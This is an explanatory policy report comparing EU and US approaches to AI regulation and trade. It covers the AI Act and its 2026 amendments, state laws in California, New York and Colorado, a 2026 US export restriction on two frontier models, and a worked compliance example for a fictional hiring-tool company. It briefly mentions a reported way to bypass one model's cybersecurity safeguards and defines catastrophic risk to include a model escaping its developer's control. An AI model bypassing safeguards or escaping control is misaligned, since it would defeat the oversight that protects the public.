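In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering joint AI research, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It also committed the two governments to align AI policy and develop AI standards together. None of this work depends on food standards, but the memorandum was to take effect alongside substantive progress on the May trade deal, which gave the United States a way to link the memorandum to food standards.

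The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, attributes the breakdown to continuing trade disagreements over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules, and the Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Kirkwood thinks the Online Safety Act may irritate the United States even more than the tax.

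It is hard to say how much each complaint contributed. Food was part of the dispute, but the digital rules seem to have been harder to resolve. Talks restarted in February 2026, and the points Kirkwood describes as still deadlocked in October were the digital services tax and online safety. Britain said in August that it was willing to discuss the tax, after the Trump administration had threatened a 100% tariff and insisted this was "not a bluff" (Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

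As of late October, the deal had been only partly revived. Some of the £31 billion of investment that technology companies announced alongside it has since fallen through. In June the British business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested that Britain and the EU should explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

The episode shows that cooperation on AI standards can stall even when the two governments agree about AI, because a government that wants a concession on food or tax can withhold other things its partner values.

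### Where recognition worked

The EU and the United States have also settled several food disputes quietly. Since June 2012 each has accepted the other's organic certification, so producers who once needed two certificates, with two sets of fees and inspections, now need only one. Their organic rules differ, most awkwardly on antibiotics. American rules forbid them for livestock altogether, while European rules allow them for sick animals. American growers, however, could spray antibiotics on organic apple and pear trees to fight fire blight, a bacterial disease. The two governments therefore made exceptions that require European exporters to show that their animals received no antibiotics, and American exporters to show the same for their apples and pears.

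Organic food is a useful comparison with chicken because the label describes only how a farmer produced the food, and a laboratory cannot reliably tell an organic carrot from an ordinary one. Countries on both sides of the Atlantic can therefore recognise each other's rules about production methods if they broadly agree on which methods are acceptable and trust each other's inspectors. This is encouraging for AI because the EU AI Act also regulates how a company develops and documents its system.

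Trade in live oysters, mussels, clams and scallops took longer to restore. The EU and the United States reopened it in 2022, after about a decade. Both wanted to keep sewage bacteria out of shellfish, but American authorities classify harvesting areas mainly by testing the water, while European authorities test the flesh of the animals. Regulators examined each other's systems and found that they gave equivalent protection. At first, the EU admitted shellfish only from Massachusetts and Washington State, and the United States only from Spain and the Netherlands.

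The third case is the closest to the chicken dispute. In February 2013 the EU allowed slaughterhouses to wash beef carcasses with lactic acid, after an American request and a favourable opinion from EFSA. It acted under the same legal provision the Council had used to refuse the poultry washes. A wash can hide poor hygiene on beef as easily as on poultry, so the EU requires slaughterhouses to include the wash in their hazard-control systems and bars them from using it on carcasses with visible faecal contamination.

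This approval weakens the European case against the poultry washes, because it shows that the EU can allow a rinse and still insist on hygiene before it. The cases differed partly in their evidence, since EFSA was satisfied that lactic acid works but had found the data on peroxyacids inadequate. Lactic acid also occurs naturally in meat and did not have a bad public reputation, while chlorine had been in the headlines for years.

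In all three cases the two sides already wanted much the same result, and regulators could check it in practice through inspectors, bacterial counts or slaughterhouse conditions. The two sides kept the scope narrow and dealt with the remaining differences through exceptions or conditions. Businesses on both sides could benefit, since European slaughterhouses may also use lactic acid. Few voters noticed any of these decisions, so they did ministers little political harm. Hardly any of this was true of the chicken dispute after 2008.

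Even successful recognition can be temporary. A 2018 EU law set 31 December 2026 as the end date for the EU's recognition of organic standards in countries such as the United States, unless a treaty replaced that recognition or the EU changed the law.

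## Is Europe precautionary about AI and the United States permissive?

The common description of Europe as precautionary about AI and the United States as permissive fits software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. From December 2027 the EU will make companies prove that such software meets its rules before they sell it, and almost nowhere in the United States will require this. The description fits the most advanced AI models much less well, so the food disputes are an imperfect guide to what comes next. In June 2026 the US government abruptly ordered an American company to cut off foreign users from two of these models.

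### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. It applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. The law firm Cooley lists the start dates as they stand after the AI Omnibus, the regulation that amended the act in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
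|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | No sale or use | 2 February 2025 |
| Banned practices added in 2026 | "Nudifier" apps, systems that generate child sexual abuse material | No sale or use | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | Hiring, credit, education, law enforcement | Detailed requirements and conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
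| High-risk systems, embedded in products | Safety components of toys and medical devices | Detailed requirements and conformity assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation, plus risk management for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 |

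Most AI falls outside these categories, so a company can sell a spam filter or a video game without special proof. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems embedded in products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the harmonised standards were late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, and without them nobody could be sure what an authority would accept. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

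The AI Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. An AI function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. Machinery makers now follow EU machinery law instead of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to go further and end registration for systems that companies judge to be exempt, but Parliament and the member states kept a simpler form of registration.

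A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new requirements take effect can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid duties that apply to an identical tool launched a month later. A strictly precautionary law would not make that distinction. The exemption may not last long, because software companies change their products often.

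The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect, by banning nudifier apps, which create fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers some general image generators. A provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with its system and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this.

### Precaution or known harm?

Whether a rule is precautionary depends on what legislators knew when they wrote it. When the EU regulated high-risk uses of AI in 2024, it was responding, for several of those uses, to harm that had already happened. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against them, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool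 after discovering that it marked down women's CVs.

The procedure still puts the burden of proof on the seller, much as governments do with car brakes. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company with a new hiring tool will have to show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, kept records and made human oversight possible. It will have to do this even if nobody suspects the tool of discriminating, but it will not have to show that the tool is harmless.

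The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are more precautionary in substance. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", or a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, not evidence that it has caused harm. Legislators were thinking partly of dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, which had little or no record of actual harm in 2024.

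However, the act's requirements are fairly modest. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They do not need the Commission's permission before release. This approach resembles the weak version of precaution in the Rio Declaration.

The bans have mixed origins. Nudifier apps had hurt people well before the EU acted. In 2023, for example, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo circulated fake nude images of more than 20 girls. Europe had much less experience of social scoring, and the ban on it rests mainly on a moral objection to governments or companies rating people's general behaviour. A developer could not overcome that objection by proving that its scores were accurate, just as toxicological evidence could not persuade ministers who disliked the idea of washing chicken in chemicals.

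### Restraint in Washington, rules in the states

In 2025 the US federal government removed AI rules and tried to stop states from making their own. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January. An AI Action Plan followed in July, as Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025) notes. Republicans in Congress also tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

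Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 11 December, called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace 50 different state standards. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the administration needs a court or Congress to override one, so the order also asked officials to draft legislation.

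Meanwhile, California and New York had focused their regulation on the developers of the most advanced models, and Colorado on decisions about individual people.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

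New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher, but Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it uses the same thresholds as SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

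Neither state requires approval before release, but a developer must publish its plans and can face penalties if it misleads the public or breaks its own commitments. In one example of enforcement after the event, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

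### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to copying Europe. Its 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, an approach that the National Law Review compares to the EU's. The act would have given developers and the businesses using their systems a duty of care to prevent discrimination, and required them to manage risks and carry out impact assessments. The law never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis complained about its complexity when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed it to June 2026.

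In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, which Mondaq describes as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation, and cites the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules. The EU's delay may therefore have made it a little easier for Colorado to scale back its own rules.

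Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the old act's duty of care and impact assessments. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, loans, insurance, healthcare and some public services. Developers must tell their customers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are. A business that uses such a tool must tell people so in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

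Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and doesn't let individuals sue. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, objects that Colorado did not narrow the law enough, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The state has agreed not to act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within two weeks after that ruling. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that xAI can make the request up to 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules, so companies may not risk a penalty until well into 2027.

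### Washington changes course

After a year of opposing AI rules, the US administration began to want to examine new models before their release. Mondaq calls this a notable departure and attributes it to the abilities of the newest models. The main concern was cybersecurity, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump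 postponed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land.

Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. A European developer therefore could not look up whether its model would qualify, whereas anyone can read the EU's threshold in the AI Act.

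On 12 June, ten days after the June order, the government imposed a mandatory restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone (AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)), probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

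The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of such export controls. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The company considered the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

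The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The company restored access worldwide the next day.

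This was precaution in the ordinary sense, as the government restricted a product because of what it might do, before anyone had publicly established that it had done harm. It was also an unusual trade barrier. In the beef and chicken disputes, the importing side kept the product out, but here the exporter's own government stopped foreign customers from using it. European companies that relied on the models lost access, and no European authority had a say.

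### What Congress might do

Two sets of proposals in Congress would replace some of this improvisation with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require large developers to publish frameworks much like those in California and New York, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would override state laws on developing models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them, so most of Colorado's law would probably survive. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum that states now require into a national maximum.

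Senate negotiators have discussed going further, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. When the report appeared in September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

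News From The States judged in late September that Congress was unlikely to act before the November elections (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers, which they take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect the result to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks it could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Trump can still veto any bill, and he may want a weaker law than the Democrats do. But both parties have taken part in the drafting, which makes some federal rule for the most advanced models more likely than it looked a year ago.

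### Has Europe always been the cautious one?

Researchers have disagreed about whether Europe is generally more precautionary than the United States. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the American political scientist David Vogel compared five decades of their policies on food, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products. He argued that the stricter new rule was usually American between about 1960 and 1990, and usually European after that. The United States led Europe on car exhaust, for example, and in the 1970s banned most aerosol sprays containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Europe later adopted stricter rules on hormone-treated beef, genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals.

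Vogel attributed this reversal to growing public alarm in Europe after scandals such as mad cow disease, changes in which politicians held power, and the different standards of evidence each side came to demand. In the United States, Republicans turned against new regulation, and courts and agencies increasingly expected a formal risk assessment before the government acted. He did not attribute the reversal to lasting differences in national character, which could hardly explain such a change.

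A weakness of his method is that he chose well-known cases, and a risk in this field often becomes well known because Europe and the United States disagree about it. The law professor Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which includes a statistical comparison as well as a dozen detailed case studies. They compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks from the literature, drew 100 at random, and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

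Averaged over all 100 risks, they found no significant difference between Europe and the United States for the whole period. They did find that European rules became modestly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, which gives Vogel some support. But for individual risks, the most common pattern was that the same side stayed stricter or the two stayed equal. The case studies were also mixed. Europe was more cautious about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while the United States was more cautious about new medicines, fine particles in the air and the risk of mad cow disease spreading through donated blood.

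A drawback of random sampling is that it gives an obscure chemical as much weight as climate change. Trade conflicts tend to arise over prominent risks, so Vogel's selection may better predict where governments will disagree, while Wiener's may better show how much the two systems differ overall. Neither book covers the AI rules, which came more than a decade later.

If the pattern Vogel describes held, Europe would be stricter than the United States about any major new technology, and the AI Act fits that pattern. Since June 2026, however, the evidence has looked more like the mixture Wiener describes, with Europe stricter about some uses of AI and the United States readier to intervene over others. The current positions may also change. American permissiveness about AI could fade within a generation, as Vogel found that American caution about chemicals and car exhaust did.

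### The gap by type of AI

The gap is widest for everyday high-risk uses. From 2 December 2027, an American company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to complete a conformity assessment before it offers a new product in the EU. In Colorado it will have to give its customers documentation, and those customers will have to notify applicants and sometimes explain their decisions. New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit of such tools since 2023. In most of the United States, the company faces only general laws, such as those against discrimination, which are normally enforced only after someone complains.

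Colorado's retreat has widened this gap, since its original act would have required American companies to do some of the work at home that the EU will require. Under the new law, a company that sells only in the United States has little reason to prepare the evidence the EU will require. Its adaptation and proof costs for entering Europe are therefore likely to be higher.

The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews many AI medical devices before sale, so the makers of these high-risk systems are used to providing evidence in advance in both the United States and Europe. Regulators in the two places may still ask for different evidence.

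The gap is narrowing for the most advanced models. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, and none of them requires a licence before release. A developer can reuse much of its work for one law to comply with the others, and the EU has a code of practice that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

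Penalties still differ greatly. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU's rules also cover some models that California's and New York's do not, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of theirs.

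The United States could end up with stricter control over the release of AI models than Europe. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market, but the AI Act gives it no general power to approve models before release. The power that US senators discussed in September would let the federal government block a model before it reached the market.

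The EU and the United States differ more over everyday uses of AI, but this difference has barely begun to affect trade because the EU's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The EU has already postponed them once, and American companies and officials have strong reasons to ask for another delay before then.

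## What must an American company do to sell high-risk AI in Europe?

The strength of the case for another delay depends partly on how much work the high-risk rules involve. Rankwell, a fictional Denver company with 60 employees and a turnover of €12 million, sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters a ranked list. It wants to launch this tool in Germany and France in early 2028, a few weeks after the rules for such systems take effect. Its duties come from the AI Act as amended by the AI Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act in full.

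### Is the tool high-risk?

The act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates among its high-risk uses. Rankwell could not avoid this classification by arguing that its tool only advises recruiters. In its recruitment examples, the European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

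Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as Rankwell's tool does when it predicts from a CV how well someone would do a job. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system.

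The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that, under the draft, a clause forbidding high-risk uses does not protect a company whose marketing or documentation makes such uses foreseeable.

Rankwell's tool sends each CV to another company's large language model. Rankwell is still the "provider", the company responsible for compliance, because it turned a general-purpose model into a hiring tool. The act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information and technical access that Rankwell needs. A company with 60 employees may struggle to get much more than the supplier's standard terms.

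### Changing the product

Rankwell must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The main risk of a hiring tool is discrimination. If the software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, for example, it will probably hurt mothers more than fathers. Rankwell could remove that factor or limit its weight, then test the new version against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. The act does not specify the thresholds.

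Preparing the data may be the most work for an American exporter. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible and suited to the place where customers will use the tool. Software trained on American CVs may undervalue a German apprenticeship. Rankwell would probably need job applications from Europe to test its tool and perhaps to retrain it. A tool trained and tested on data that reflect the local setting is presumed under the act to meet the requirement on local suitability.

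Checking for ethnic bias can require data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The act lets a provider use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The tool must also record events automatically, and Rankwell must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, overrule its rankings and stop it. Rankwell must state in the instructions how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

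Rankwell can base its European instructions partly on the customer documentation that Colorado's new law requires, but complying with that law will not prepare it for the harder European requirements.

### Proving that it complies

Before the launch, Rankwell must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the tool meets the requirements. The documentation covers the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results and any changes the company already plans to make. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Rankwell also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing its software, managing data and dealing with incidents. The act allows small companies to keep these procedures simpler.

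It then has to take five formal steps:

1. It checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process against the act. This is the conformity assessment.
2. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance.
3. It adds the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods, in digital form.
4. It appoints an authorised representative in the EU.
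5. It enters itself and the tool in an EU database.

Only foreign providers need an authorised representative. This person or company checks that Rankwell has done the paperwork, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from authorities. A representative who has reason to think that Rankwell is breaking the rules must resign and tell the authorities why, so a careful one will probably want more evidence of compliance than Rankwell's signature.

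After launch, Rankwell must collect and review evidence of how the tool performs, and correct or withdraw it if it no longer complies. It must also report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which companies like Rankwell will need only three months later.

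### Who does the checking?

No outsider examines Rankwell's tool before it goes on sale. The procedure differs for other kinds of high-risk AI.

| Kind of system | Examples | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone uses | Hiring, credit scoring, grading exams | The provider |
| Biometric systems | Recognising faces in a crowd, reading emotions | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them |
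| AI in regulated products | Medical devices, toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

Biometric companies could choose self-assessment if the harmonised standards were available, but the standards are late, so the companies would currently need a notified body. Besides reviewing documents, the notified body can demand access to the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and it audits the company during that time. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

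A maker of AI medical devices goes through the usual procedure for such devices, which now also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

For a company that may assess itself, most of the burden is the cost of adapting its product. Rankwell has to find European data, test for bias and perhaps redesign its tool, but it pays no certification fee, does not wait for a laboratory and does not repeat American tests for a European examiner. It can launch on the day it signs its declaration, whereas Tesla spent 18 months satisfying RDW before it could sell its software in the Netherlands.

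Self-assessment leaves Rankwell less certain of its position than a certificate would. An authority can ask for the file years later and disagree with it, whereas a certified company at least knows that one qualified examiner was satisfied. The Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to hiring tools and other stand-alone uses through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. Even without a new law, proving compliance could then cost Rankwell considerably more.

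### When does an update need a new assessment?

Rankwell must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to the tool. A change made after launch is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the tool's intended purpose.

The idea comes from EU rules for ordinary products, and it works well for a toaster, which doesn't change after it leaves the factory. If the manufacturer fits a stronger heating element to next year's model, its engineers know which hazard has changed and can measure the temperature. Rankwell, by contrast, can change its software for every customer overnight, and an update meant to rank engineers better might also lower the scores of older applicants, which the company can discover only by testing for it.

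*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then also uses the software to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, and because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

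Schnurr finds other changes much harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, without changing the software.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups.
- It changes the weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which makes the tool considerably more or less accurate.

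The last of these would worry Rankwell most, because it depends on a model that its supplier updates. The supplier could retire the version Rankwell tested, and Rankwell would then have to assess the replacement.

A provider can avoid some of this by describing future changes in the original assessment. Rankwell could write that it will retrain the tool every three months and release a new version only if the gap between men's and women's chances of making the shortlist stays below a stated limit. Updates within that plan would not count as substantial. The broader the plan, the more Rankwell has to test before it launches. The Commission's guide to product rules says that when a new assessment is necessary, companies need not repeat tests on parts the change did not affect.

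Even a planned update to one AI system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, the second system may start to miss patients in danger, although nobody has changed it. The act's definition applies to one system at a time and does not deal well with these effects on other systems.

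Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, but his examples show why a very narrow one would be risky. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines that could settle some of these cases.

### Machinery and other regulated products

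Before the Omnibus, a company selling an industrial robot with an AI safety system would have had to follow both the machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), whether to exempt machinery was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters of the exemption argued that the two laws duplicated each other and would slow innovation.

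The exemption they won is limited. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, including ones on risk management, data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These are to apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's manufacturer will deal with one law instead of two, but it will probably have to build much the same product.

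Medical devices and toys remain under the AI Act. Their manufacturers may combine the paperwork for the AI Act and the product's own law in one file. They may also get further relief, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act requirements that it can limit where the product's own law already provides equal or better protection. A foreign government seeking equivalence would ask the Commission for the same kind of comparison, but comparing two EU laws will be easier because the same institutions wrote both and the same courts interpret them.

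The Omnibus also helps makers of some connected products. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of its radio signals, and those signals do not affect anyone's health or safety, that assessment no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

### What will it cost?

No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody has measured the full cost. The best-known figures are forecasts from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law.

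In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It separately estimated that customers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission assumed that companies already did some of the required work.

The Commission also paid for the study behind that assessment, in which Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated a higher cost. For a system of the same value, they put the cost of meeting the requirements at €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost, if the company had done none of the work before. About €21,300 of this, or nearly three-quarters, was for data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which is mostly adaptation cost. The other €8,000 was for records and information, which is closer to proof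 cost. An outside assessment, which Rankwell does not have to pay for, would add €16,800 to €23,000.

The largest item was the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Rankwell's initial bill would be about €29,000 if it already had a suitable system and €222,000 to €359,000 if it had to set one up. Rankwell has only one high-risk product, so it can't spread the expense of the system over several products as a company with ten could.

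Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation drew a much more alarming conclusion from the study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He also calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

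Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung, who co-wrote the original study, replied that Mueller had misread it. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small part of the market, and only to companies that had none of the required measures. Many companies already test their software and keep records because their customers expect it.

The reply convincingly rejects Mueller's €31 billion figure, which he could reach only by applying the extra cost far too widely. His €400,000 figure is easier to defend because it matches the top of the study's range for a quality management system plus a year's maintenance. It therefore represents a bad case for a small company rather than a typical one.

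All these forecasts are now of limited use because they are based on the law as the Commission first proposed it, before Parliament and the member states rewrote parts of it and the Omnibus simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. They also predate the boom in products built on large language models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems to the Commission, but this figure is second-hand, from a news site, and not based on measured costs.

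### Do American companies pay more?

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by ITIF in September 2026, Nagrath argues that the burden falls disproportionately on American companies because they supply so much of Europe's AI. She cites an industry report in which 65% of the main companies in European healthcare AI are American, and notes that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. She expects Chinese companies to gain on their American rivals because they sell little AI in Europe and so avoid most of the expense.

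These market shares suggest that American companies will pay much of the total cost. They do not show that an American company pays more than a European one for the same system, and Nagrath gives no cost per system. Her chatbot figure also has little relevance to the high-risk rules, which do not cover most chatbot uses.

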